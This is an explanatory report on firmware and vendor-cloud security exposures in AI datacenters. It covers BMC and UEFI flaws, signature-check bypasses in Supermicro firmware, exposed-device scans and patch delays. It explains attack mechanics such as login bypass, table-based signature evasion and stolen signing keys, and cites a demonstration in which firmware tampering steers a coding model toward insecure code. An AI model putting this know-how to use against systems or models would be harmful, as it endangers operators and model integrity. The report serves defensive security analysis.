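# Cloud Connectivity and Firmware Control as Security Exposures in Datacenter Hardware

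## Firmware, management controllers and vendor clouds in an AI datacenter

An AI datacenter houses servers that train and run AI models, along with the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Almost every device in it, down to the power supplies inside a server, contains a small computer. Firmware is the software stored in such a device that starts it and controls its hardware, beneath any operating system. Datacenter operators seldom write firmware. They buy devices with it already installed and depend on the suppliers for new versions for the rest of each device's life.

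That dependence takes two forms that matter for security. Many devices accept new firmware only if it carries the supplier's digital signature, and this firmware control lets the supplier decide what the device can run. Some devices also have a required cloud connection, meaning they lose some or all of their functions without a link to the supplier's online service. Either arrangement lets the supplier affect machines inside the datacenter, as can anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems. Maity (2026), in *The 5-Headed Hydra of AI Data Center Control*, complained that most of the industry had treated firmware as an afterthought. Maity has a commercial interest in this claim as chief executive of AMI, a company that sells server firmware, but security researchers report roughly the same thing.

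### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity reaches the site as alternating current, but batteries and solar panels supply direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current. The inverter's firmware controls when it connects and how much power it passes. The inverter's manufacturer usually writes this firmware, and the manufacturer or an installer updates it, on site or remotely. Batteries also have controllers, which monitor cell voltage and temperature and disconnect the pack when a reading leaves the safe range. The battery maker or the company that assembled the storage system normally writes the controller firmware, and the same company's technicians usually update it.

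An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load from stored energy when mains power fails. Units from Schneider Electric, one of the large makers, connect to the network through a management card that has its own firmware. Without that card, a customer cannot monitor or manage the unit remotely (Schneider Electric, 2026). Who may update the card depends on the model. For all but one of the big three-phase models, only service staff qualified by Schneider can install new card firmware, during commissioning or a maintenance visit, according to Schneider Electric's *Secure Network Management Card System* (2025). A customer without a service contract has to buy a visit. For other models, customers can update the cards themselves with a Schneider tool that matches firmware to each device and updates a whole fleet at once.

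Power distribution units (PDUs) deliver power to the racks, and smarter models also measure it and switch individual outlets. The manufacturer writes the firmware, and the operator can often install it. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on Panduit PDUs describes an update in which an administrator uploads a file through a web page and every PDU linked to the first one then updates automatically. This is convenient, but it also means that a bad file spreads to all the linked PDUs.

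Cooling controllers run the pumps, fans and chillers. Their makers write the firmware, and either the operator or the maker's service staff installs it. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes PDUs and cooling controllers as products of a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains. APC, Schneider's brand for this equipment, uses the same family of management card in UPS units, rack PDUs and cooling equipment. When researchers published a group of flaws called Ripple20 in 2020, the notice to customers therefore had to cover all three types of product.

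The server itself contains many more devices. NVIDIA is the dominant maker of AI chips, and its *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, for a July 2026 release, lists firmware versions for a single AI server. The list covers power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, switches from Broadcom, signal-boosting chips from Astera Labs, network adapters from Intel, and drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. Updating the processor side of the machine one component at a time takes about 85 minutes. These suppliers also have suppliers of their own. Eclypsium's *Server Infrastructure Security for Enterprises* cites a US Government Accountability Office count in which one major server maker had 65 direct suppliers and more than 200 at the next tier, making components in 39 countries.

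The most powerful of these small computers is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which sits on the motherboard and can control the server even when the server is switched off. An administrator can use it to view the screen remotely, change startup settings and install other firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* calls this access essential where machines are too numerous or too remote to visit. It also reports 18 vulnerabilities that NVIDIA's researchers found in a widely used BMC firmware package written by AMI. According to TechSpot, AMI's code runs in servers from Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Huawei, NVIDIA and many others, so a server's brand doesn't reliably show who wrote its BMC firmware. The server maker adapts the code and releases updates, and the operator installs them.

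InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) also notes that organisations often leave BMCs to the staff who run the hardware, while security teams' tools operate at a higher layer and may detect nothing there. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that scans by the security company runZero had found 86,000 BMCs reachable from the open internet, which no BMC should be. An operator with enough engineers can replace the supplier's code. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, moved to OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, partly to get faster patches. Operators can repair this code themselves, but it can still have serious flaws. In September 2026, runZero disclosed critical ones in OpenBMC in *Lights Out* (todb, 2026).

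UEFI is the standard for the firmware that starts a server's main processor and loads its operating system. Three specialist companies, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, write much of this firmware, and all three build on an open-source codebase called EDK II, as Dan Goodin of Ars Technica explained in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). The server maker adapts the firmware for each model, and the operator installs it.

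Network cards run firmware from the card's maker, which on NVIDIA's AI servers is often NVIDIA itself. The release notes for NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.5* list its ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 cards alongside the server's other components. Lenovo builds servers around the same parts and has the operator update the newer ConnectX-8 from the server's operating system using NVIDIA's software.

The last component is the accelerator, the chip that does the arithmetic of AI, usually a graphics processor (GPU). The chip's designer writes its firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* tells the operator to download packages from the company's support portal and install them through the BMC or from the operating system. Some of the new firmware takes effect only after a complete loss of power, so the operator must unplug the machine or switch it off at a PDU, which means that a server update can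 involve a device several steps back along the power path. In NVIDIA's larger systems, the power shelf also has firmware, which NVIDIA lists by version alongside the firmware for the compute nodes and the switches that connect the GPUs across a rack.

### Signing and secure boot

To sign firmware, the supplier uses a secret key to compute a signature from the finished file, and nobody without the key can produce that signature. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them, and it rejects any file that fails the check. Supermicro's *Secure Firmware with Cryptographic Signing* describes the usual arrangement, in which the company signs all firmware for its newer servers and the server checks the signature during installation. Supermicro also sends updates for the main firmware through the BMC, which compares a version marker so that an attacker cannot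 reinstall an old release with known vulnerabilities. This check is called rollback protection.

Secure boot applies the same check every time the machine starts. A small piece of fixed code, the root of trust, verifies the first stage of firmware before running it, that stage verifies the next, and so on up to the operating system. Every later check depends on the root of trust, which nothing earlier can verify. The order in which devices start also matters. Cloudflare wanted to extend its checks to the BMC because the BMC often starts as soon as the server has power, before UEFI has loaded.

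UEFI secure boot uses a hierarchy of keys. The holder of the top key, called the platform key, approves the keys that can change the list of permitted software. NVIDIA's July 2026 release added a newer Microsoft key to the DGX B200, and NVIDIA signed that change with its own platform key. By default, then, the customer who owns the machine relies on NVIDIA and Microsoft to decide which software it will start.

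A valid signature proves that someone signed a file with the right key, but not that the file is harmless or that the keyholder signed it. Cloud companies saw this problem early. *Firmware Integrity in the Cloud Data Center* (Yeoh, 2018) summarises a position paper in which they asked hardware makers for a way to verify the very first code a server runs "by the cloud provider and not just by the manufacturer". Attestation, in which a device produces a signed report stating which firmware it is running, partly meets this request.

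### What a cloud connection exposes and what firmware control exposes

If equipment requires a cloud connection, the operator must keep a channel open through the site's firewall at all times or lose functions. A supplier account at the other end has authority over the equipment. An attacker who steals a supplier employee's password or finds a vulnerability in the cloud service may be able to do whatever that account allows. With a UPS or a PDU, the permitted commands can be enough to cause harm, such as switching off an outlet, without any malicious code. The equipment also works less well if the supplier has an outage, goes bankrupt or drops the product, even without an attack.

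Many vendor links are optional. According to a Schneider Electric support page, the company's datacenter software can fetch its list of available firmware from the company's server, but an administrator can also load the list by hand. Even this optional link creates a little dependence, because updates already on the list may disappear when a scheduled check fails to reach the server.

Disconnecting a datacenter from the internet does not stop a supplier with the signing key from changing what its devices do through firmware updates. The customer carries the update file inside and installs it, as NVIDIA's customers do with files from the support portal. A thief who has copied the key, or a government with legal or practical power over the supplier, can use the same route. The device would accept an update from any of them because the signature is the same. Refusing updates is a poor defense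 because it leaves every known flaw unfixed.

Firmware control and cloud connectivity each make the other more dangerous. An attacker who steals a supplier's signing key can sign a malicious update, but still has to get it onto the devices, perhaps by tampering with a download site or reaching a baseboard management controller (BMC). If the attacker has only the supplier's cloud account, they can send only the commands that the service offers. With both, they can write new firmware and deliver it to every customer overnight.

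### Accidental flaws, compromised suppliers and hostile suppliers

The EDK II case of autumn 2026 is a large example of an accidental flaw. The faulty calculation dates from April 2008 and sits in the code that lets a server load its operating system over the network. Google's researchers used it in tests to start unsigned software with secure boot switched on. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that AI systems at Google and Anthropic found the flaw separately, in May and early September, and that no attacks using it were known as of December 2. The shared code was corrected on October 15, but servers could not get the fix until their makers built and released new firmware. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) reports that HPE's corrected versions are dated November 11 to 13, four weeks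 later, and that Anthropic expects the whole rollout to take months. The supplier is an ally against accidental flaws, and the best defence is to find them early and install its patches fast.

A well-meaning supplier can still be compromised by an intruder. In 2021 the criminal group RansomEXX stole 112 gigabytes of data from the hardware maker Gigabyte, including AMI's source code. According to TechSpot, security researchers later studied the leaked code and found two serious flaws in AMI's BMC firmware, which they reported. An attacker could have found the same flaws and kept them secret. The code was stolen from Gigabyte rather than AMI, so the safety of a supplier's secrets also depends on the partners who hold copies. If the stolen data had included a signing key, installing updates promptly would have been the wrong response, because the thieves could have signed a malicious update.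 Useful defenses are strict protection of keys inside the supplier, a delay or a small trial group before an update is installed everywhere, and a way to revoke a stolen key.

A hostile supplier can use an update as the attack, either by its own plan or because a government ordered it. Patching and key protection do not help, because the harmful file really does come from the supplier. The remaining defences cost more: buying from several suppliers, inspecting hardware and code independently, isolating the device to limit the damage it can do, or refusing to buy it. This level of suspicion is excessive for most purposes, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the same about planted hardware flaws. For a datacenter that rival states would both have to trust, however, the paper treats every company in the chip supply chain, including NVIDIA, TSMC,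 Micron and Intel, as a possible source of a hidden weakness. It finds no settled way to establish the confidence that such a site would need. Allegations of this kind about Chinese power equipment have had the most public attention, but the same reasoning applies to any supplier whose government is the buyer's adversary.

The three can be hard to tell apart from inside a datacenter. A deliberate weakness can look exactly like a programmer's error, and a hostile supplier has good reason to disguise it as one.

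### What is at stake for AI

The most damaging theft from an AI datacenter would be of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy has the model. A server must load the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server's BMC or UEFI works beneath the operating system's protections. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that theft could erase years of technological lead, and that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

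Sabotage is harder to notice. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes an October study by the security company Eclypsium on the effects of tampering with the firmware and software beneath a running model. A small change could push a coding model towards insecure code, for instance by making it choose an unsafe component. NVIDIA worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), and the companies stress that ordinary security tools would not detect the tampering. Eclypsium sells protection against this problem, and a demonstration falls short of a real-world attack, but NVIDIA had little to gain from exaggerating the weakness of machines it sells. A training run looks at least as exposed, since errors introduced over weeks could end up in the finished weights and stay there after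 the operator has cleaned the servers.

Attackers can cut off a datacenter's power or cooling without access to its servers. The American Security Project warns that a cooling failure can lead to cascading shutdowns and destroy hardware. It also warns that attackers who switch a facility's workload on and off could make its power demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, enough to threaten the surrounding grid.

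### One shared key and a thousand separate risks

Suppose a site has 1,000 devices, each with an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 devices. Now suppose all 1,000 accept updates signed with one key, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker obtains the key and compromises every device. The expected loss is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 devices.

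The average number of devices lost is the same in both cases, but the chance of losing all of them at once is very different. It is 1% with the shared key and 0.01^1000, or 10^-2000, with independent risks, which is effectively zero.

| | Independent risks | One shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of devices lost | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance of losing more than 50 | below 10^-18 | 1% |
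| Chance of losing all 1,000 | 10^-2000 | 1% |

Whether independent compromises or a shared signing key is worse depends on the harm. If a single compromised server is enough to steal a model's weights, independent compromises are much worse, because at least one server will almost certainly be compromised every year. For backup power, the shared key is worse. Operators keep spares to cover a few failures, so they can manage the loss of ten units, but losing every unit at once causes a blackout. The most cautious sites duplicate everything, including servers and cooling. If both halves accept firmware signed with the same key, the duplicate offers no protection against a thief who has that key.

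The example simplifies both cases. A thousand identical devices are not independent, even with separate keys, because they run the same code and one accidental flaw affects them all. An attacker who steals the shared key must still deliver a false update to compromise any device. The 1% is also only an assumption. A good supplier may guard one key far better than a thousand customers guard their devices, and if the key's risk were 0.01%, the expected loss would fall to a tenth of a device. The supplier's customers would then be safer on average, but they would still face a small chance of all being compromised on the same day.

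### Why operators accept these arrangements

Operators accept vendor control and vendor connections because keeping firmware up to date themselves takes a lot of work, and missed updates are a security risk too. Schneider Electric describes customers who could not find the latest firmware or tell whether they had installed it. These customers have old flaws in their UPS cards today, while the supplier's key may never be stolen. An AI datacenter with thousands of servers cannot send a technician to update each one, because a full round of updates takes more than an hour per server.

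Remote diagnosis is the other attraction. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, said at the end of 2025 that it was remotely monitoring more than 10,000 critical systems. It installs a communication device at the customer's site for continuous contact, and promises faster repairs and support without the cost of extra on-site staff. Vertiv now offers a single service that uses machine learning to predict faults in UPS units, batteries, liquid cooling and, according to DataCentreNews UK, battery storage systems. These are a seller's claims, and they describe the size of the service better than its effect. The reasoning is still sound, because a specialist who sees the same fault at hundreds of sites will usually recognise it sooner than a local engineer who has never seen it.

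Few of these benefits require the riskiest form of the arrangement. Diagnosis requires readings to leave the site, but a link can send them out without letting commands in. The supplier must write patches promptly, but the customer can download them, try them on a few machines and install them on the rest a few days later. The delay leaves the remaining machines exposed if attackers are already using the flaw. Handling patches this way also requires skilled staff on site, an expense that many operators bought the vendor's service to avoid.

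## The AMI server-management flaw and shared firmware code

Operators who leave firmware to their suppliers also have to wait for those suppliers to repair it. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a serious flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI licenses to server makers. AMI had a fix ready, but operators could not install it until each server's maker had built it into its own update. Lenovo's customers waited more than five weeks. As far as anyone knows, the flaw was an ordinary programming mistake, and it had nothing to do with a vendor cloud.

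### What the flaw allowed

Administrators can send commands to a modern BMC through Redfish, a standard interface that runs over ordinary web connections. Software on the server can also reach the BMC over an internal link, and some BMCs don't require a password for requests from that link. According to Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025), an attacker elsewhere on the network could make a request look as if it came from the server, and the BMC would accept it without a login.

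NIST, the US standards agency that runs the national vulnerability database, describes the consequences only as a possible loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that an intruder could control the server remotely, install malware or altered firmware, ruin parts of the motherboard, or trap the server in a cycle of restarts that its owner could not stop. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in firmware for an HPE server and an Asus server, and found it in an ASRock Rack device by reading the code.

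Eclypsium gave the flaw a severity score of 10, the maximum on the industry's standard scale, for a BMC that anyone on the internet can reach. It gave the flaw a 9.6 for a BMC on an internal network. That difference is small, given that an attacker who must first break into a management network has far more work to do.

AMI had patched a similar flaw in the same interface in 2023. Eclypsium found that the patch fixed the original problem, but that a new flaw with much the same effect had since appeared. It could not tell whether the new flaw came from an incomplete repair or a later change elsewhere in the code. Customers who had installed every update were therefore still vulnerable.

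### What is known of the attacks

Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it disclosed the flaw, but warned that an exploit would not be hard to write. On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Federal agencies had until July 16 to apply the fix or stop using the product. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reported that this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Two of the company's staff checked this by downloading and searching the full list, a method that would miss a badly labelled entry but is otherwise convincing.

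Very little else about the attacks is public. In Eclypsium's *BTS #54* (2025), a podcast recorded a week after the listing, the company's researchers had no evidence linking the attacks to any group or country and did not know what the intruders had done once inside. The host had asked a language model to guess, and it suggested three groups, largely Chinese, but that guess is not evidence. The listing is fairly good evidence that at least one real attack took place because, according to the host, CISA checks outside reports before adding an entry.

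Attackers had used BMCs before. The slides for runZero's August 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference list JungleSec, a 2018 ransomware campaign, and iLOBleed, malicious firmware that could wipe a server's disks on command. Vlad Babkin, who found the AMI flaw, suggested that the catalogue had no BMC entry until 2025 because attackers struggled to reach the networks where BMCs sit, or because they succeeded without anyone noticing. At least some did go unnoticed for a while. The security company Amnpardaz found iLOBleed in HPE's BMCs in 2021, but it had been there since about 2020.

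### From AMI to the server maker to the operator

One mistake at AMI reached many brands because many server makers use its MegaRAC firmware. Network World lists AMD, Ampere, ASRock, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Huawei, NVIDIA, Supermicro and Qualcomm among the companies known to use it. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*, on an earlier group of AMI flaws, also names Dell, Inspur and Quanta. A listed company's servers did not necessarily all have the 2025 flaw, since several of these makers use other BMC firmware in some models, and only MegaRAC versions 12.0 to 12.6 and 13.0 to 13.4 contained the flaw.

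The code is also in products that few people would think of as servers. NetApp (2025) warned its customers because some of its data storage systems contain MegaRAC BMCs. Eclypsium found the same firmware in some Dell switches.

AMI in turn builds on code from others. According to runZero's *Latest lighttpd vulnerability*, the security company Binarly reported in April 2024 that BMCs based on MegaRAC contained an outdated, flawed copy of lighttpd, an open-source web server, as did BMCs from Intel and Lenovo. A newer version of lighttpd had fixed the flaw, but nobody had announced the change as a security fix or given the flaw a CVE number, which companies normally use to track flaws, so firms further down the supply chain could easily miss it. The flaw was of medium severity, but a worse one could have spread the same way.

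The repair of CVE-2024-54085 had to pass from AMI to the server makers and then to the operators.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | Eclypsium discloses the flaw and AMI has fixed versions | 0 |
| March | HPE releases updates for its Cray XD670 | 20 at most |
| April 17 | Lenovo releases its update | 37 |
| June 25 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 106 |
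| July 16 | Deadline for US federal agencies | 127 |

HPE was among the fastest vendors to release a fix, and the XD670 is a machine for AI and scientific computing, so some AI operators could patch early while others had to wait. Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025) described a slow patching effort across the industry in late April. *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw*, an extract posted by itwbennett, said Asus's updates were dated between March 12 and 28 but appeared on its site only that week, though nobody had confirmed exactly when. NetApp published its notice on March 28 and still marked it as interim on April 9.

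The operator then adds its own delay, which is the hardest to measure from outside. Installing the update requires taking the server out of service. Eclypsium notes that AI training runs can last weeks and cost millions of dollars, so an operator halfway through one has a strong reason to postpone. New servers also need the update because they usually arrive with old firmware.

Operators also have to work out which of their machines have the flaw. Each server maker numbers its firmware in its own way, sometimes differently for each model, and the numbers may not correspond to AMI's. Babkin said that the only precise test was to try the attack on one's own servers, and Eclypsium published test files for this. Some machines are so old that their makers will never update them. CISA's instructions were to stop using such products, which at worst means buying a new server. The podcast's host doubted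 that many agencies could do that within 30 or 45 days.

### The October 2026 UEFI flaw

The EDK II project's fix for CVE-2026-97631, a flaw from autumn 2026, had to pass through AMI and the other UEFI firmware companies before it reached the server makers, an extra step compared with the 2025 BMC fix. HPE took about four weeks to release corrected versions, compared with less than three for its BMC updates in 2025. Two different flaws at one maker are too few to prove that the extra step caused the delay, but each added company has to test the change before passing it on.

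The flaw affected nearly every major supplier of UEFI firmware. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, reported that even Project Mu, Microsoft's hardened version of EDK II, was vulnerable. This flaw is much harder to exploit than the AMI flaw. The target must be set up to load its operating system over the network, and the attacker has only a few moments during startup and must tune the attack to the specific hardware. Few home computers load their operating systems this way, but datacenter machines often do because it avoids installing software on thousands of them one by one.

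### NVIDIA's examination of BMC firmware

NVIDIA, whose AI servers, including the DGX H100, depend on BMCs, had examined AMI's code before the 2025 disclosure. Its security researchers presented their findings at DEF CON in 2023. They had no source code, so they extracted the firmware from a device and reverse-engineered it. They found the 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working attacks to see how much damage the flaws could do.

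From the BMC, the researchers took control of the server's operating system without a password for it. Secure boot was off on the test machine, but they also showed that an intruder in the BMC could switch it off by changing the stored UEFI settings. Secure boot therefore offers limited protection on a server whose BMC is open to attack. The firmware also lacked several standard protections against memory errors. NVIDIA considers these protections a minimum for modern systems, and their absence made the attacks much easier to write.

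Despite its size, NVIDIA could not repair the firmware alone because AMI supplied its BMC code. NVIDIA sent technical reports to AMI, which wrote the patches and coordinated their release among its own customers. NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices in parallel so that its customers would not have to wait for AMI's.

The two sets of AMI flaws are worse in combination. Babkin pointed out that an intruder could use the flaw Eclypsium found to bypass the login, then use one of those NVIDIA found to run code on the BMC. A server maker that had judged some of NVIDIA's findings too minor to patch because an attacker would need to log in first would have left its customers exposed to this attack.

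### Counting exposed BMCs in 2026

Estimates of how many BMCs are reachable from the internet vary widely, largely because researchers count different things.

| Scan | Date | Devices found | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclypsium | March 2025 | about 1,000 | Interfaces possibly open to the AMI flaw |
| Censys | July 2025 | 4,110 | Devices apparently running MegaRAC, judging by their certificates |
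| Lava | July 2026 | 36,872 | BMCs that answered an older management protocol |
| runZero | August 2026 | 83,659 | BMCs of any make |

Lava, a datacenter security company, found 36,872 BMCs that still offered IPMI, a 22-year-old management protocol. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reported that 24,650 of them gave out password hashes, or scrambled versions of passwords, before anyone had logged in. An attacker can test guesses against a hash offline without triggering a lockout. Lava's team got into some BMCs within minutes by guessing simple passwords. The headline figure of more than 36,000 vulnerable machines is somewhat too high, because about a third of them did not give out a hash.

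Researchers published this weakness in 2013. It is part of IPMI's design, so any device that follows the standard has it, and an ordinary patch won't remove it. BTW Media points out that operators have long known the remedies, which are to restrict who can reach the BMC and to avoid weak passwords. Academic researchers counted about 100,000 exposed controllers in 2013, and thirteen years of warnings have reduced the problem but not ended it.

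runZero's scan, led by its founder HD Moore, covered more kinds of device. The researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, to collect 170,869 addresses and then sent harmless queries to each. Of the 126,151 that answered, 83,659 were BMCs, slightly fewer than the 86,000 in press reports. Another 875 were power distribution units. More than a fifth of the total were decoys, machines that defenders set up to attract and study attackers. On IPMI, runZero's numbers are close to Lava's: 40,634 hosts answered and 24,129 gave out a hash. Two companies scanning within weeks of each other and getting such similar results is good reason to trust the count.

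The company also examined about 130,000 devices on internal corporate networks (the press reported 120,000), and nearly all were BMCs. TechRadar reported more than a dozen new flaws, but runZero's slides list 123 confirmed findings, nine of them critical, across 31 vendors. Most require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in firmware from three vendors, do not. Before the research, an attacker without a password could easily have taken over 2.0% of the internet devices and 8.3% of the internal ones. With the new flaws, those shares rose to 22.9% and 29.2%.

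runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists OpenBMC, AMI's MegaRAC, and BMC firmware from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, H3C, and Fujitsu among the affected products, so switching brands would not have helped much.

runZero used language models for much of the work of finding flaws. It collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and used 38 billion tokens, the chunks of text that models process, in a month. It also tested eight models on the same dozen problems in one piece of HPE code. Every model found six of them, while the two hardest were each found by only one model. People still had to separate real flaws from false alarms, and most leads came to nothing. Even so, a small team can now search a whole industry's firmware in weeks, and an attacker could do the same without reporting the results.

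### What internet scans miss

An internet scan cannot reach a BMC behind a firewall, where most BMCs should be, so a low count of exposed devices may be weak evidence about the state of the rest. runZero found 694 HPE BMCs that still had their factory passwords, in use at 84 organisations. Only six of those BMCs were on the public internet.

Decoys account for some of the difference between runZero's internal and external results. The company included them in the total when it calculated its internet percentages, whereas the internal sample had none. Without the decoys, the share of internet devices that an attacker could easily enter rises from 22.9% to about 29%, the same as on internal networks. For weaknesses known before the research, a gap remains, with about 2.5% on the internet against 8.3% internally. This would be expected if attackers and worried owners had already removed many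 of the internet devices with well-known holes, but nobody had yet had a chance to do so for the new ones. runZero calls this survivor bias. Fewer such devices have been removed from internal networks, so an intruder may find many old flaws still open there.

None of these figures is a count of AI servers. SecurityBrief describes the interfaces that Lava found as spread across enterprise, cloud and AI datacenters, but a scanner normally sees only a management login, which doesn't show whether the machine behind it is an AI server. runZero tried to identify the servers behind 87,735 controllers and succeeded for 2,758, about 3%. Many of the exposed devices are probably old office machines, since large datacenter operators tend to keep their BMCs on separate networks. Babkin made the same point in 2025, when he guessed that a search of the whole internet might find 15,000 BMCs. runZero's later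 count was more than five times higher, so even specialists can overestimate how careful operators are.

For an AI company, whether any of its own BMCs are reachable matters more than the total. An administrator's workstation that can connect to one BMC can often connect to thousands, and the AMI flaw would have worked on all the unpatched ones with the same effort. An Eclypsium employee described an intruder using such a workstation to switch off an entire datacenter.

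### Separating the management network

Cloudflare's account of how it handled earlier BMC flaws in its Quanta-built servers shows what a careful operator does. Only some of the firmware versions in use were vulnerable. Quanta supplied a patch, which Cloudflare tested and installed. In the meantime, attackers had few ways to reach the BMCs, because Cloudflare keeps BMC traffic on separate management networks that nobody can reach from outside the datacenter. Staff connect through designated intermediate machines that check their identity and permissions. The company also limits which programs on a server can contact its BMC, disables the default accounts, and logs every login, restart and firmware change. It checked those logs and found no sign of malicious activity.

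Separation would have blocked most outsiders from using the AMI flaw while operators waited for a patch. It does less against an intruder who is already on a server. The internal link between a server and its BMC often requires no password, so someone with full control of the operating system may be able to enter the BMC and from there the management network. Companies that rent out whole physical servers are especially exposed, because their customers have that control by design. Only some BMCs let the owner close the internal link, and doing so disables some management functions.

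Wiring can also undo the separation. Many BMCs can share the server's main network port, and some switch to it by default when the dedicated port has no cable connected. The BMC is then on the ordinary server network, where the access rules were not written with it in mind.

Attackers can also get around the barrier through the software that manages the servers. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, a program that cloud operators use to set up physical servers. A malicious user with permission to deploy a server could make Ironic send any command the user chose to that server's BMC. Ironic needs access to the BMCs to work, so a firewall would let the commands through.

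runZero recommends putting each BMC on its own network segment where possible, so that an intruder in one cannot attack the others. It also advises operators to turn off IPMI and use only Redfish. This would remove the 2013 password weakness and many of the newer flaws. It would not have stopped the AMI attack, which came through Redfish. To help operators check their internal networks, runZero released its scanner as open-source software, as Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reported.

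A late patch may also fail to remove malware that is already installed. iLOBleed pretended to accept firmware upgrades while staying in place, so a BMC's own report of its firmware version is weak evidence once an intruder has controlled it. A hardware root of trust can provide a more independent check, although some malicious firmware has also passed signature checks.

### Does open-source firmware solve the problem?

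With OpenBMC, operators such as Cloudflare can fix the code themselves instead of waiting for AMI and the server makers. Its supporters can also point out that closed code provides little secrecy, since runZero unpacked firmware from 33 of 40 vendors with standard tools and no secret keys.

OpenBMC's code has still had flaws as serious as AMI's. In September 2026, todb disclosed ways to bypass the login and gain higher privileges through OpenBMC's handling of IPMI. Aqua Security's *CVE-2021-39296* describes an earlier flaw, which Google's researchers found in 2021, that let an attacker skip authentication and take full control of the system. The faulty code was public in both cases. runZero found closely related mistakes in closed firmware from three vendors, which suggests that IPMI is hard to implement safely whoever writes the code. Removing the old protocol might improve security more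 than publishing the source code.

OpenBMC is also becoming shared code, as MegaRAC already is. runZero lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C among OpenBMC's users, along with the largest cloud companies. A single bug in it could affect as many brands as the AMI flaw did.

Most buyers will also get OpenBMC from a server maker, so they will still have to wait for that company to release fixes. IBM ships its own version of OpenBMC on its Power servers. In May 2026, it disclosed a flaw that let anyone on the network disrupt the BMC without logging in, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-7254* (2026) lists the remedy as IBM's firmware release FW1110.20 or newer. Two months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7868* (2026) recorded another flaw that let users with read-only access make themselves administrators. It also affected FW1110.20, so customers who had promptly installed IBM's May fix needed another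 update from IBM.

Open-source firmware can spare an operator the wait for a vendor's fix if the operator has servers that accept its own builds and engineers who can maintain the code. Cloudflare has both, since it orders servers to its own specifications. A customer who buys finished servers may be able to correct the faulty line of OpenBMC and compile a new version, but the BMC may reject it because it lacks the maker's signature.

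## Firmware signature checks that failed: Supermicro servers and leaked keys

A BMC that requires the maker's signature should reject an attacker's firmware, just as it rejects its owner's build of OpenBMC. This works only if the check covers the code the device will run and nobody outside the company has the signing key. Supermicro, which makes many of the servers in AI datacenters, needed three attempts to repair its check. Other companies have had signing keys stolen, or have sold products that trusted a key with "DO NOT TRUST" in its name.

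### How a changed file could pass

When an administrator uploads new firmware to a Supermicro BMC, the BMC checks it in three steps, according to *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), a report for the security company Binarly. It first takes the public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature from the uploaded file. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, over the signed parts of the file. Finally, it uses the key to test whether the signature matches the hash. The signatures generally rely on RSA, a common signature method, with 4096-bit keys, which are far too long for any publicly known attack to break.

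The mistake was in the second step. A firmware file has several regions, including the bootloader (the small program that starts the rest) and the core of the BMC's operating system. Some regions are not signed because their contents vary from one server to another. The BMC used a table to select the regions to include in the hash, but that table was inside the uploaded file, so whoever prepared the file could choose what the BMC checked. An attacker could keep the genuine data in an unused part of the file, make the table point there, and put different code where the BMC would run it. The hash would still be correct because the BMC computed it from the genuine data.

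Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's security research team found the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, along with two memory errors in the same update code. Supermicro announced fixes for all three in its January 2025 *Vulnerability Disclosure*.

### Why the repair took three attempts

Supermicro's first fix limited where the regions could be and which of them counted as signed. This blocked the original attack, but the BMC still searched the uploaded file for a table and used the first one it found. Binarly's researchers placed their own table ahead of the genuine one, wrote it to obey the new rules, and got their altered file accepted. They then found much the same design error in a newer board, the X13SEM-F, whose firmware uses a different kind of table. In September, The Hacker News (2025) listed the two flaws as medium severity, with scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10.

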